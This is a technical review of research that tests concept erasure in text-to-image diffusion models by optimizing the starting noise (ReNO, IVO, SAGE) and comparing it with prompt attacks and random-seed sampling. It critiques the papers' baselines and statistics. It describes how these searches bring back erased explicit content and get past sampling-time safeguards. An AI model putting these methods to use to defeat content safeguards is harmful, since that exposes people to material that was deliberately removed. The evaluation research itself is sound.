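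Tang and colleagues demonstrated drift with a small diffusion model that generates points on a ring. They chose a score that was highest at a point well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring, although the model's weights had not changed. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and optimized its noise for brightness, the average value of all pixels. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and was white after 50.

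Drift is hard to see in individual entries. Each entry has a standard deviation of 1, so adding 0.1 to every entry is a small change to each one. But the average of 16,384 random entries has a standard deviation of only 1/128, or 0.0078, so the same change moves the average by almost 13 standard deviations. A gradient that pushes many entries in a coordinated way can therefore produce very unusual noise through tiny changes to each one.

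In an erased model, drift also takes z outside the noise distribution used in erasure training. If the model generates a parachute from such a z, the result may reveal a gap in the erasure that no randomly drawn seed would expose. Seed search avoids this problem because it draws every z at random, but it can still select an image without a parachute if the scorer rewards some other feature.

### The safeguards

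DOODL rescales z after each round to keep it on what Wallace and colleagues call the "gaussian shell". This fixes z's length but not its direction, and the constant array also lies on the shell. Clipping slows the search, but with momentum an entry could still shift by about 0.4 over 50 rounds. DOODL's random perturbations would accumulate to a standard deviation of only 0.07 over those rounds, too little to hide such a shift.

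ReNO lets the length vary, and its term for keeping the length typical is

$$K(z) = (D-1)\log\|z\| - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

K is the log-likelihood of the length, up to a constant, and it peaks at √(D−1), almost exactly 128. At a length of 130, its slope is about −4. Eyring and colleagues give K a weight of 0.01, so at ReNO's learning rate, ignoring momentum and gradient clipping, it shortens z by about 0.2 per round, a tenth of the excess. Because K depends only on the length, its gradient points towards or away from the origin, so it rescales z without changing any pattern in the entries.

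Direct Noise Optimization also tests whether the entries look independent. Its regularizer cuts z into m short pieces z₁ to z_m, each with k entries, and computes

$$M_1 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i z_i^\top - I\Big\|$$

M₁ measures how far the average piece is from zero. M₂ compares the variances and correlations within the pieces with those of independent entries. Both should be close to zero. Standard inequalities then limit the probability that random noise would give values at least this large. For M₁ the limit is

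$$p_1 = 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m M_1^2}{2k}\Big)$$

capped at 1, and M₂ has a similar limit, p₂. With k = 2, the default, the constant array has m = 8,192 and M₁ = √2, which gives p₁ = 2e^(−4,096). If instead every random number appeared twice in a row, M₁ would be near zero but M₂ would be about 1, and p₂ would be roughly e^(−650). The optimizer maximizes the concept score plus γ(log p₁ + log p₂), where γ sets the strength of the regularizer.

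Tang and colleagues shuffle the entries before cutting them up and average over 100 random shuffles, since ordinary noise should still look ordinary in any order. Shuffling makes the test less dependent on how the entries happen to pair up, but it also discards their arrangement, so the test cannot tell a random draw from its sorted copy. It can still detect copying indirectly. An array with only 4,096 distinct random numbers tends to have an average about twice as far from 0, and a variance about twice as far from 1, as ordinary noise of the same size. Tang and colleagues report that their measure gave the fourfold copy a low probability.

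In the brightness experiments, the regularizer slowed the search slightly and kept the animals much closer to the colour in the prompt. It made less difference when the target was a score from a model trained on human preferences. Tang and colleagues think this is because such models already penalize strange images.

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) tests independence with a Fourier transform, which splits the array into waves of different frequencies. Random noise spreads its power roughly evenly across these frequencies, while the constant array puts all of its power into one. The regularizer averages the wave sizes in groups of 16 and penalizes groups whose average is far from the expected value. It also checks the mean and variance of the entries.

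To compare regularizers, Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard pattern and tried to turn it into noise for the generator FLUX with each one. After 10,000 steps, penalties on the length, on the mean and variance, or on how often extreme values occur all left a strong checkerboard. The regularizer from Direct Noise Optimization left some visible structure and unnatural textures in the image. The frequency-based regularizer gave a clean image in about a fiftieth of the time. Like Tang and colleagues, though, Hwang and colleagues shuffle the entries first, and they caution that a low value of their loss doesn't guarantee that an array is Gaussian.

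They also optimized FLUX's noise for an aesthetic score and used two other scorers to check the images. Without a regularizer, the aesthetic score rose while the other two fell, and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts. With the frequency-based regularizer, all three scores were higher than with any alternative.

No noise regularizer can fix the flaws in a scorer, because even ordinary noise may produce images that exploit them. ReNO combines several scorers to guard against this. Eyring and colleagues suspect that an aesthetic scorer that doesn't take the prompt as input is especially easy to exploit, since optimizing for it raised the score without always improving the image.

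In an erasure test, a regularizer that is too weak may let the search recover the concept only from noise that would never occur, while one that is too strong may cause the search to miss starting noises that do bring the concept back. Tang and colleagues recommend tuning the regularizer's strength, γ, separately for each scorer and prompt.

### How far the noise moves in practice

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo and on erased versions of it, and measured how the noise changed. The table gives their averages for the original SD-Turbo. Two calculated columns show the angle between the initial and optimized noise, and what the distance between them would be if both lay exactly on the sphere.

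| Steps | Cosine similarity to start | Angle | Distance expected on the sphere | Distance measured | Mean log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9979 | 3.7° | 8.3 | 8.2 | −23,284 |
| 20 | 0.9929 | 6.8° | 15.2 | 15.3 | −23,337 |
| 30 | 0.9870 | 9.2° | 20.6 | 20.6 | −23,337 |
| 40 | 0.9810 | 11.2° | 25.0 | 25.0 | −23,313 |
| 50 | 0.9748 | 12.9° | 28.8 | 28.8 | −23,304 |

The expected distance comes from the geometry of a sphere. Two points at radius 128 whose directions have cosine similarity c are separated by

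$$d = 128\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

For c = 0.9748, this gives 28.8, which matches the measurement. Two independent draws are almost perpendicular and about 181 apart, so the optimized noise stayed fairly close to its starting point.

The log density shows that the noise moved along the sphere, which the match in distance can't establish by itself. If z had instead moved 28.8 units in a straight line at right angles to its starting direction, the cosine would have been almost the same, at 0.9757, but the length would have grown to 131.2. The log density would then have fallen to about −23,662, more than four standard deviations below the average for random noise. The measured log density of −23,304 corresponds to a length of 128.4 and is only 56 below that average, within the standard deviation of 90 for a single draw.

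After 50 steps, the average distances for the erased models (AGE, EAP, ACE and ESD) were between 26.6 and 28.3, slightly less than for the original model. The number of steps, the learning rate and gradient clipping all limit how far z can move, so similar settings would tend to produce similar distances even if concepts were harder to find in some models than in others.

These measurements show that the length stayed ordinary and the direction changed by about 13 degrees. The log density depends only on the length, so it adds no further check. None of these measurements shows whether the entries still look independent. For example, if ordinary noise were rotated 12.9 degrees towards the constant array without changing its length, the cosine, distance and log density would all match the 50-step results to within normal variation. But the average entry would be about 0.22, 29 standard deviations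 from zero.

There is some reason to suspect such a change. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO made SD-Turbo's images more varied across 50 seeds, and they hypothesize that it does so by adding structure to the noise and shifting its mean away from zero. Comparing the optimized noises' averages, histograms and unshuffled frequency spectra with those of fresh random draws would test this with little computation.

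## Experiments that optimize noise for a score on the finished image

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*. They took versions of the one-step model SD-Turbo in which explicit content had been erased by one of five methods, and used ReNO to look for starting noise that would bring the content back. For each erased model, they tested 200 starting noises, using 10 seeds for each of 20 prompts describing the erased content. They generated an image from each noise before and after optimizing it, and a detector called OpenNSFW2 estimated the probability that each image was explicit.

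| Erasure method | Mean probability before | Mean probability after | Increase | Share of images above 0.5 that the final mean allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0–58% |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0–46% |
| RECELER | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 2–100% |
| ESD | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 22–100% |
| ACE | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0–86% |

The mean detector score rose for all five models, but it doesn't show how many images counted as explicit. A mean of 0.29 over 200 images could come from 58 images scored at 1 and 142 at 0. It could also come from 200 images scored at 0.29 each, none of which would count as explicit at the 0.5 cut-off the paper uses elsewhere.

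The last column is calculated from the means. The share of images above the cut-off can be at most twice the mean, and it could be zero unless the mean exceeds 0.5. The means alone are enough to establish that more images crossed the cut-off only for ESD, whose share was at most 18% before the search and at least 22% after it. It is also unclear from the means whether the increase came from most of the 20 prompts or only a few.

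### The search and the measurement used different scorers

ReNO's reward uses four models (CLIP, HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward), none of which is a detector of explicit content. The erased concept influenced the search only through the prompt, because the reward is higher when an image matches the prompt. The search did not use OpenNSFW2, so ReNO had no gradient to exploit that detector's errors.

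This indirect target may make the models look more robust than they are. Better lighting or composition can raise the reward without restoring the concept, and ReNO keeps the image with the highest reward even if an earlier one showed the concept more clearly. Following a concept detector's gradient might recover more, but with a greater risk of reward hacking.

OpenNSFW2 could still misjudge the images that ReNO produced, and Komaei Koma and colleagues report no human labels for them. The detector agreed well with people on images from random seeds. Annotators labeled 2,000 of those images per model, and for each of the five methods, the share they marked as explicit was within 1.3 percentage points of the detector's share on a larger set of prompts.

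A larger weakness is that the experiment has no random-seed baseline. ReNO generates an image at every step and returns the best, so the scores could rise somewhat through selection even if the gradient were useless. Random seeds recovered the concept fairly often in a separate test with 4,000 images per model, where the detector flagged 20% of the images from the ESD model and 7.4% of those from EAP. If every draw had an independent 20% chance, 50 draws would almost certainly include a flagged image. The true chance would be lower because prompts differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why the experiment needs the baseline.

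The five methods also rank in the same order on both tests. ESD had the highest rate with random seeds and the highest mean after ReNO, followed in both cases by RECELER, ACE, AGE and EAP. The gradient search therefore added no information about which model was most thoroughly erased.

### From one step to fifty

This experiment is much faster with one-step models because they call the denoiser only once. Eyring and colleagues report that ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for DOODL and 40 minutes for D-Flow, another method that optimizes the noise of multi-step models. At those speeds, optimizing the 1,000 starting noises in the erasure test would take 6 to 14 hours with ReNO, about a week with DOODL and about four weeks with D-Flow.

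The results may not carry over to models that sample in 20 to 50 steps, and Komaei Koma and colleagues list multi-step generation among the settings they did not explore. One reason for doubt is classifier-free guidance, which SD-Turbo does not use. Suppose ESD training reaches its target exactly, so that the edited model's prediction for the concept prompt is u − η(p − u), and its unprompted prediction stays at u. Guidance with factor w then gives

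$$\hat\epsilon = u + w\big[u - \eta(p-u) - u\big] = u - w\eta\,(p-u)$$

With η = 1 and a common guidance setting of w = 7.5, the sampler pushes away from the concept 7.5 times as hard as the edited prediction does alone. It repeats that push at every step, so the effect of a starting noise that favours a parachute has to persist through fifty corrections instead of one.

However, later denoising steps don't always undo a concept that early steps have established. Lu and colleagues ran the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then let an erased model finish the image. A model erased with RECE, a closed-form method, could complete the erased concept from this start. Recovering a concept through a noise search is harder because the erased model also has to run the early steps.

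### The missing multi-step experiment

No published study appears to optimize the starting noise of a multi-step erased model by backpropagating a concept score from the finished image, but several experiments come close.

Lu and colleagues used a classifier's gradient on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but left the starting noise random. They trained a small classifier to recognize the erased concept in latents at any noise level. At each denoising step, they moved the current latent to increase the classifier's confidence, with a step size that depended on the noise level. The gradient passes only through this classifier, so the method does not backpropagate through the sampler. It recovered traces of concepts even from models that had resisted the group's other tests. But the classifier affects every denoising step and was trained on the concept, so it may supply some of the content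 that the erased model lacks. A change to the starting noise is made only once, before sampling, and the erased model then generates the image without further intervention.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) traces a classifier score back to the starting noise of ordinary multi-step models, with no concepts erased. Its system, SAGE, searches for noise from which a model fails to draw the object named in the prompt. SAGE adds a perturbation d to the starting noise z and adjusts d to lower the classifier's score for that object. The paper reports that, even with half-precision arithmetic and 80 GB GPUs, a standard gradient attack succeeded far less often than SAGE because the gradient vanished over the many denoising steps.

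SAGE avoids the long chain by giving d a shorter route to the image. During the search, it also mixes d into the latent at an intermediate step t:

$$z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d$$

The gradient can now reach d only through the steps after t. When the search ends, SAGE removes this link and generates the final image from z + d. This last run is essential because a change that removes the object when added halfway through might have a different effect when added at the start.

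To test an erased model, a researcher could reverse the sign to raise the score for a parachute. They would also have to keep the noise ordinary, because SAGE lets each entry of d vary between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can be as long as a typical z.

Work on inversion suggests that some starting noises can make an erased model produce the erased concept. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) used 50-step inversion to turn pictures of churches, parachutes and other erased concepts into starting noises for models edited with ESD, SPM, AdvUnlearn and other methods, and the models could reconstruct the concepts from these noises. But inversion starts with a picture of the target, while a score on the finished image gives a gradient search only a direction, so the search might never reach the same noises. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) also relies on a reference picture. It optimizes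 a latent until the erased model's noise predictions for it match those for the reference, then gives the model the decoded image alongside a text prompt.

The main practical obstacles are time, memory and unreliable gradients. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma and colleagues note that existing training methods treat each generated image as a constant to save the memory needed to backpropagate through the sampler. Their method scores finished images with a classifier, but uses the score only to weight each image in training.

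These obstacles no longer prevent the experiment. Direct Noise Optimization runs through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most erased models are based on version 1.4, which has the same architecture. Tang and colleagues' aesthetic search took three minutes, and at that rate 1,000 starting noises would take about 50 hours on one GPU.

### A fair test on parachutes

A harmless object is a better subject than explicit content because more people can inspect and label the images. Parachutes also leave more room for a gradient search to outperform random seeds. When Komaei Koma and colleagues prompted SD-Turbo with the object's name, a classifier recognized a parachute in 85.8% of images from the original model, 0.6% from the EAP model, and none from the other four erased models. Churches were harder to erase, and the classifier still recognized them in 2.2% of images after ESD and 3.8% after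 AGE. Cassette players would be a poor choice because the classifier recognized them in only 5.6% of the original model's images.

**The search classifier** should be hard to fool. Liu and colleagues first found that most of the apparent failures SAGE turned up were errors by the classifier, which had missed an object in the picture. They then added up the probabilities from several classifiers, including one trained only on the outlines of objects so it would respond to shape. Human checks confirmed over 80% of the failures found with this combination.

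The sum of the classifiers' probabilities works well for making an object disappear, because it is low only when every classifier gives a low probability. An erasure test needs a score that is high only when every classifier gives a high probability, but a single fooled classifier can supply most of the sum. If one of four classifiers gives 0.99 and the rest give 0.001, the sum is 0.993, almost the same as when all four give 0.25. Adding the natural logarithms of the probabilities separates the two cases, with totals of about −20.7 and −5.5. A search for parachutes should therefore maximize the sum of the log probabilities.

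A separate classifier should then evaluate the images. The InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 pair from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* would suit this test, but the two networks learned from the same photographs and may share mistakes. For example, both might treat a person against an open sky as evidence of a parachute. This error is plausible because Liu and colleagues found starting noises that produced an object's usual background without the object.

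The random-seed baseline should get the same computing time as the gradient search, on the same GPU. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so 50 gradient steps take roughly as long as generating 150 images. If each image has a 2.2% chance of showing a church, 150 independent draws would produce at least one church 96% of the time, so the gradient search could improve little on random seeds. At 0.6% per image, the chance of at least one parachute is 59%.

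Even the models that produced no parachutes need this baseline, because Komaei Koma and colleagues evaluate each erased object on 500 seeds, and 500 images without a parachute are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. In both searches, the search classifier should choose one image, and only that image should go to the evaluation classifier. Counting a success whenever any of the 150 random images passes the evaluation would give random sampling 150 chances and noise optimization only one.

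**Human annotators** should label the selected images from both searches, mixed with images from the original model, without knowing the source of each image. They should record whether each image contains a parachute, so that the success rate has a clear meaning. With 200 independent starting noises and a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

The same search should also be run on a model that never learned to draw parachutes. If it could produce a parachute there too, finding one in an erased model would not be evidence that the erasure had left anything behind. *TINA+* (2026) reports that null-text inversion, which adjusts the vectors that represent an empty prompt, can produce recognizable images resembling the target even from a diffusion model with random weights. That method changes more than the starting noise, so a search over noise alone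 may not have the same problem.

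## Experiments that optimize noise to match the original model's predictions

Li and colleagues published Initial Latent Variable Optimization (IVO) in January 2026 and revised it in May. IVO compares the erased model with the original model partway through sampling and looks for starting noise on which the two agree. Scoring the finished picture instead would require carrying a gradient back through every denoising step. The experiments cover multi-step erased models and several harmless concepts: parachutes, garbage trucks, the tench (a freshwater fish) and the style of Van Gogh.

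P4D, a prompt attack from 2023, changes the wording until the erased model's noise prediction matches the one the original model makes for the forbidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared P4D with their own UnlearnDiffAtk, which doesn't use the original model and looks for wording that helps the erased model denoise a picture of the concept. On an ESD model with parachutes erased, P4D succeeded on 48% of 50 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 54%. IVO, a later method, has much the same target as P4D, but it keeps the prompt fixed and changes the starting noise z.

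### From KL divergence to a single squared error

An IVO search goes as follows:

1. Take a reference picture that shows the concept and run DDIM inversion on it, which gives a first z.
2. Compare the erased model's noise prediction with that of a surrogate, by default the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a middle step of sampling.
3. Move z to reduce the loss, and repeat.
4. Generate an image from the optimized z with the erased model.

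A noise that succeeds goes into a pool, and later searches with other prompts can reuse it.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L(z) = \mathcal L_{\text{match}}(z) + \mathcal L_{\text{direction}}(z)$$

Distribution matching penalizes the gap between the two models' predictions, and direction calibration is meant to keep the picture faithful to the prompt.

The matching term comes from the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Consider a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. It draws each new latent from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the noise prediction, and whose variance σ² is the same for both models. For two such Gaussians, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². The means differ only because the predictions differ, so the divergences over a whole run add up to

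$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

where w_t is a weight fixed by the noise schedule. If the sum is small, the two models produce similar images. IVO keeps one term of the sum, from a single middle step.

This reasoning applies only to random samplers, because the weights contain 1/σ² and grow without limit as the sampler becomes deterministic. With DDIM, each z leads to exactly one image, so there are no longer two overlapping distributions to compare. The squared error is still a sensible measure of disagreement, but the KL divergence no longer justifies it.

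Keeping one step out of a hundred is the larger approximation. Li and colleagues justify it partly by stating, without a citation, that the weight peaks midway. The textbook weight behaves differently. If β_t is the share of noise that training step t adds, then

$$w_t \approx \frac{\beta_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4's training schedule, this weight is about 0.006 at the start of sampling, falls to its minimum of 0.0033 about 60% of the way through, and rises to 0.5 at the end. In the January version, IVO computed its loss at the 60th of 100 steps, almost exactly where differences between the models' predictions get the least weight. The middle steps could still contribute most if the predictions differ most there, but that would have to be measured.

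Li and colleagues found that optimizing many steps together badly damaged the images. When they optimized the 10th, 35th, 60th and 85th steps separately, the 35th and 60th tied for the highest success rate, but the 60th took fewer iterations to reach it.

The January experiments also used losses other than squared error by default: a cosine loss for matching and an L1 loss (the absolute differences) for direction calibration. Using cosine for matching probably matters little. If two predictions have the same length ℓ, their squared distance equals 2ℓ²(1 − cos), so the two losses rank candidates in the same order.

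### Two ways for the models to agree

The matching term contains no parachute detector, and the models can agree on a picture with no parachute in it. ESD makes this easy to see. Suppose its training reached the target exactly, and let p and u again be the original model's predictions with and without the prompt. The erased model then predicts u − η(p − u), and its squared distance from the original's prediction is

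$$\big\|p-[u-\eta(p-u)]\big\|^2 = (1+\eta)^2\,\|p-u\|^2$$

Minimizing this loss means looking for latents on which the word "parachute" barely changes the original model's prediction. The loss is low when a latent already shows a parachute clearly, because the word then adds nothing. It is also low when the word has no effect for some other reason, and the finished picture may then contain no parachute.

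A real ESD model only approximates its target, and the direction term may help separate the two cases. Still, the calculation is a reason to expect the starting point to matter a great deal. Inverting a picture of a parachute starts the search near latents of the first kind, which a random start does not do.

### What the equations leave unclear

The KL argument compares the two models on the same latent, but Li and colleagues' equations don't specify which latent each model receives. Both could receive the same one, or the surrogate could follow its own path, perhaps from the reference picture, and so give the erased model a fixed target that contains the concept. The second kind of search would be much less likely to end with the models agreeing on an image without a parachute.

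*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a later paper that uses IVO as a test, restates it according to the first reading, with both models receiving the same latent, prompt and time at every iteration. It calls the two terms concept reactivation and semantic anchoring. It also shows examples of erased concepts returning in models treated with ESD, STEREO and ConceptPrune, a method that removes selected neurons.

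One of Li and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with that reading. They replaced the original model with an erased surrogate, and in one test, both the surrogate and the model under attack were ESD. If the two are the same network with the same inputs, their predictions are identical, so the matching loss and its gradient are zero. Yet IVO succeeded on 98% of prompts. Either the surrogate received different inputs, the two ESD models were different copies, or the matching term did not bring the concept back. In the last case, the inverted starting noise would be mostly responsible.

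It is also unclear how the gradient gets from a middle step back to z. If the sampler runs to the 60th step, the gradient has to pass through all the steps before it. Storing those steps would take far more than the 15 GB the paper reports, so the program would need checkpointing. Alternatively, the program could pass z directly to the denoiser with a middle time. That takes a single differentiable call, but the network then receives pure noise with a time meant for a half-finished picture. Li and colleagues had not released their code with the May version, so readers could not check which approach it used.

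### Success rates by concept and method

For parachutes, IVO's mean success rate across erased models was 87.7%, compared with 49.0% for the best prompt attack. For explicit content, the means were 79.6% and 59.8%. IVO's mean for Van Gogh's style was 91.8%. For the other two objects, the mean success rates of IVO and the best prompt attack were much closer, but results differed greatly between erasure methods.

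| Erasure method | Garbage truck, IVO | Garbage truck, UnlearnDiffAtk | Tench, IVO | Tench, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 96% | 16% | 56% | 38% |
| FMN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPM | 92% | 96% | 86% | 98% |
| SalUn | 44% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| RECE | 46% | 14% | – | – |
| STEREO | – | – | 12% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 32% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Mean | 68.3% | 66.7% | 43.0% | 39.7% |

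The two attacks often succeed on different models. On garbage trucks, IVO recovered the object from ESD six times as often as UnlearnDiffAtk did, while UnlearnDiffAtk did far better on AdvUnlearn and SalUn. Using the better attack for each model would raise the garbage truck mean to 85.3%. A tester who ran only one attack would badly misjudge some of these models. The AdvUnlearn result is also odd, because that method trains against adversarial prompts but failed on every prompt here.

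IVO mostly failed to recover tench, succeeding on 2% of prompts against both SalUn and AdvUnlearn and 12% against STEREO. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts instead of noise, did no better against any of the three, so the two kinds of search gave consistent results. IVO succeeded more often on garbage trucks, with 44% of prompts against SalUn and 32% against AdvUnlearn, so a result for one object is weak evidence about another.

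The 100% success rates for FMN are less informative than the results for ESD, because the FMN model often drew the erased objects without any search. When Zhang and colleagues gave it ordinary prompts, it drew the erased object for 46% of parachute prompts, 40% of garbage truck prompts and 42% of tench prompts. The corresponding rates for ESD were 4%, 2% and 2%.

Styles have the same problem, and the choice of classifier cut-off adds to it. Zhang and colleagues found Van Gogh's style in 62% of a UCE model's images with no attack. For ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk, the rate was 32% when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's top answer and 76% when it only had to be among the top three. A mean of 91.8% is hard to interpret without the no-attack rate at the same cut-off.

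IVO has a clearer advantage in keeping to the prompt. Its mean CLIP score was 24.8 on garbage trucks and 25.6 on tench, against 18.7 and 18.4 for UnlearnDiffAtk. This is expected, since UnlearnDiffAtk puts odd tokens in front of the prompt and IVO leaves it intact. The score can't replace a detector, though, because an image can match the rest of the prompt without showing the erased object. IVO's tench images from SalUn had a CLIP score of 24.1, close to its average, but only 2% of them showed a tench.

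### How many prompts each rate represents

Every success rate in the garbage truck and tench results is a multiple of 2%, as expected if each was measured on 50 prompts. Li and colleagues state in their checklist that the core results are means over several runs with different seeds. But averaging two runs of 50 would give an odd percentage about half the time, and none of the 24 rates is odd, so they look like results from single runs. A separate test on violent content gives rates of 46.7%, 51.1%, 55.6% and 66.7%, which correspond to 21, 23, 25 and 30 successes out of 45.

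With 50 independent prompts and a rate of 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

so the 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. The 2% on tench is one success in 50, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

Averaging over six erased models narrows the interval. The two attacks differ by 1.7 points on garbage trucks and 3.3 on tench, with standard errors of about 2.7 and 2.1 by the same calculation, so neither difference is large enough to show which attack is better. The 39-point lead on parachutes and the 20-point lead on explicit content are far too large to be sampling error.

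These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 50 searches in a cell are not fully independent. IVO can reuse a successful noise on later prompts, and when Li and colleagues tested how varied its images are, they started every search from the same reference picture. A different picture might change the rate for the whole cell, which the binomial formula doesn't account for.

Like the ReNO experiment, this one has no random-seed baseline. Li and colleagues report the average number of iterations per search, which suggests that IVO checks images as it goes and so gets several chances per prompt. They also report that, in images from models with parachutes erased, a detector found parachutes 0% of the time for RECE, 1.7% for SalUn and 25.3% for SPM. At those rates, ten independent draws would include a parachute about 95% of the time for SPM but only 16% for SalUn, so a high success rate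 on SalUn would be much better evidence that the search works.

### How well the prompt attack was run

The lead over prompt attacks also depends on how strong those attacks were. On ESD models, Li and colleagues' runs of UnlearnDiffAtk differ from the results of the people who designed it:

| Erased concept | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 54% | 12% |
| Garbage truck | 24% | 16% |
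| Tench | 36% | 38% |
| Van Gogh, top answer | 32% | 6% |

Both teams appear to have used 50 prompts, and the gaps for parachutes and Van Gogh are too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write their prompts, while Li and colleagues had DeepSeek write prompts that combine objects with colours, shapes and settings, such as a red parachute with white dots. Recovering the erased concept by adding three tokens may be harder with such prompts. The detectors or experimental settings may also have differed.

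For tench, the baseline prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged 6.4% on five erased models in the January version, and IVO averaged 48.0%. In the May version, the averages for the same five methods are 47.2% and 51.2%. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate on SPM alone rose from 6% to 98%. IVO's lead fell from 42 points to 4, almost entirely because UnlearnDiffAtk's average rose.

The lead in the parachute comparison might shrink in the same way, though it probably wouldn't disappear. Raising UnlearnDiffAtk's rate on ESD from 12% to 54% would add 7 points to its mean over six methods, and the lead is 39 points. The other parachute results would also need rerunning before the size of the lead could be considered reliable.

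### Does the search need a picture to start from?

IVO usually starts its search from noise made from a picture of the concept, so the noise already contains information about it. To see how much this helps, Li and colleagues repeated the search for explicit and violent content from several kinds of starting noise. They turned off the reuse of successful noises for this comparison.

| Start | Explicit content: success | Mean iterations | Violent content: success | Mean iterations |
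|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 68.0% | 14.4 | 46.7% | 5.7 |
| Inverted harmless picture | 62.0% | 11.6 | 51.1% | 6.4 |
| Inverted picture of the target concept | 84.0% | 5.7 | 66.7% | 4.1 |

The 68.0% from random noise is the most relevant figure here for testing erasure because it indicates that the search can work without a picture of the concept, if the tester has a surrogate model that can still generate the concept. Using a related picture added 16 points on explicit content and 20 on violent content. Each difference is borderline for a sample of 45 or 50 prompts, but together they are unlikely to be chance.

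Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why inverted starts converge faster. Textbook results of this kind assume that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false bottoms. If z* is the best noise, ℓ the step size and K the number of steps, then for suitably small steps

$$\mathcal L(z_K)-\mathcal L(z^*) \le \frac{\|z_0-z^*\|^2}{2\,\ell\,K}$$

The number of steps needed grows with the square of the distance from the starting point to z*, so going from 14.4 iterations to 5.7 would correspond to starting about 1.6 times closer.

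A diffusion model's loss isn't convex, however, and nobody has measured these distances. The ablation also only partly supports the argument, because the benefit seems to come from what the inverted picture shows. If inversion itself provided a better start, an inverted harmless picture should beat random noise. On explicit content it took about three fewer iterations but succeeded slightly less often, and on violent content it was slower.

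Some inverted starting noises may therefore succeed before the search begins. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* reports that inversion alone recovered likely starting noises for every erasure method and concept it tested. *TINA+* also feeds an inverted noise directly into the erased model, without further optimizing it towards the original model's predictions. Both tests are only indirect evidence about IVO. *TINA+* inverts the image through the erased model, while IVO inverts it through the original, and a noise found with one model may not work in the other.

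Generating images from the inverted noise with the erased model and the same prompts, before taking any gradient steps, would separate the two effects. If 50% succeeded at that stage and 84% after the search, the gradient steps would account for 34 percentage points. The same measurement for ESD would help explain the 98% success rate when ESD served as its own surrogate.

IVO's pictures are not simply copies of the reference. Li and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, which tends to place similar images near each other on a map. The reference lay closer to images that the original model made from the inverted noise than to IVO's results. They conclude that the prompt determines most of the content. The map is only weak evidence for this, because t-SNE is designed to preserve which images are neighbours and can distort longer distances.

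The optimized noises that succeed may be ones that no random seed would produce, because neither term of the loss keeps z close to ordinary noise. An inverted start may fail tests for ordinary noise even before optimization, as Bodin and colleagues found with photographs.

### Other surrogates and newer models

A tester might not have the original model, so Li and colleagues tried using erased models as surrogates in explicit-content tests against ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn. The mean success rate was 96% with ESD as the surrogate, but fell to 45% with STEREO and 37% with RECE. A lightly erased model can apparently stand in for the original, while a thoroughly erased one gives the search much less to match. This hardly matters for research on Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public, but it matters more for a company's own generator, where an outsider might have only the edited weights.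 Li and colleagues list the reliance on surrogates and reference pictures among IVO's limitations, along with its limited use when a tester sees only outputs.

The January version also reports success rates of 82% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 90% on Flux, two newer generators with different architectures. Both were protected by Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling away from unwanted content without changing the weights, and neither had undergone concept erasure. Li and colleagues also changed the search method for these tests. They turned each optimized noise into an image, which the generator then encoded again as part of its input. On Stable Diffusion 2, this extra step lowered the success rate from 86% to 56%. These results suggest that noise optimization can defeat a safeguard applied during sampling on newer architectures, but they don't show whether it would recover a concept from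 a Flux model whose weights had been edited to erase it.

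## Sampling studies: searching seeds without gradients

Seed search draws every starting noise at random, so any image it finds could also turn up in ordinary use. The simplest version runs the same prompt with many seeds and counts how many images show the erased concept.

### One seed against twenty

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma and colleagues tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 prompts from the explicit-content part of the Six-CD benchmark. For each model, they generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 per prompt with random seeds, for a total of 4,000 random-seed images. An image counted as a failure if OpenNSFW2 gave it an NSFW probability above 0.5. The re-emergence rate covers only prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

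| Model | Failures, one seed (of 200) | Rate | Failures, 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Rate | Re-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 169 | 84.5% | 3,408 | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 152 | 76.0% | 3,245 | 81.1% | 55% |
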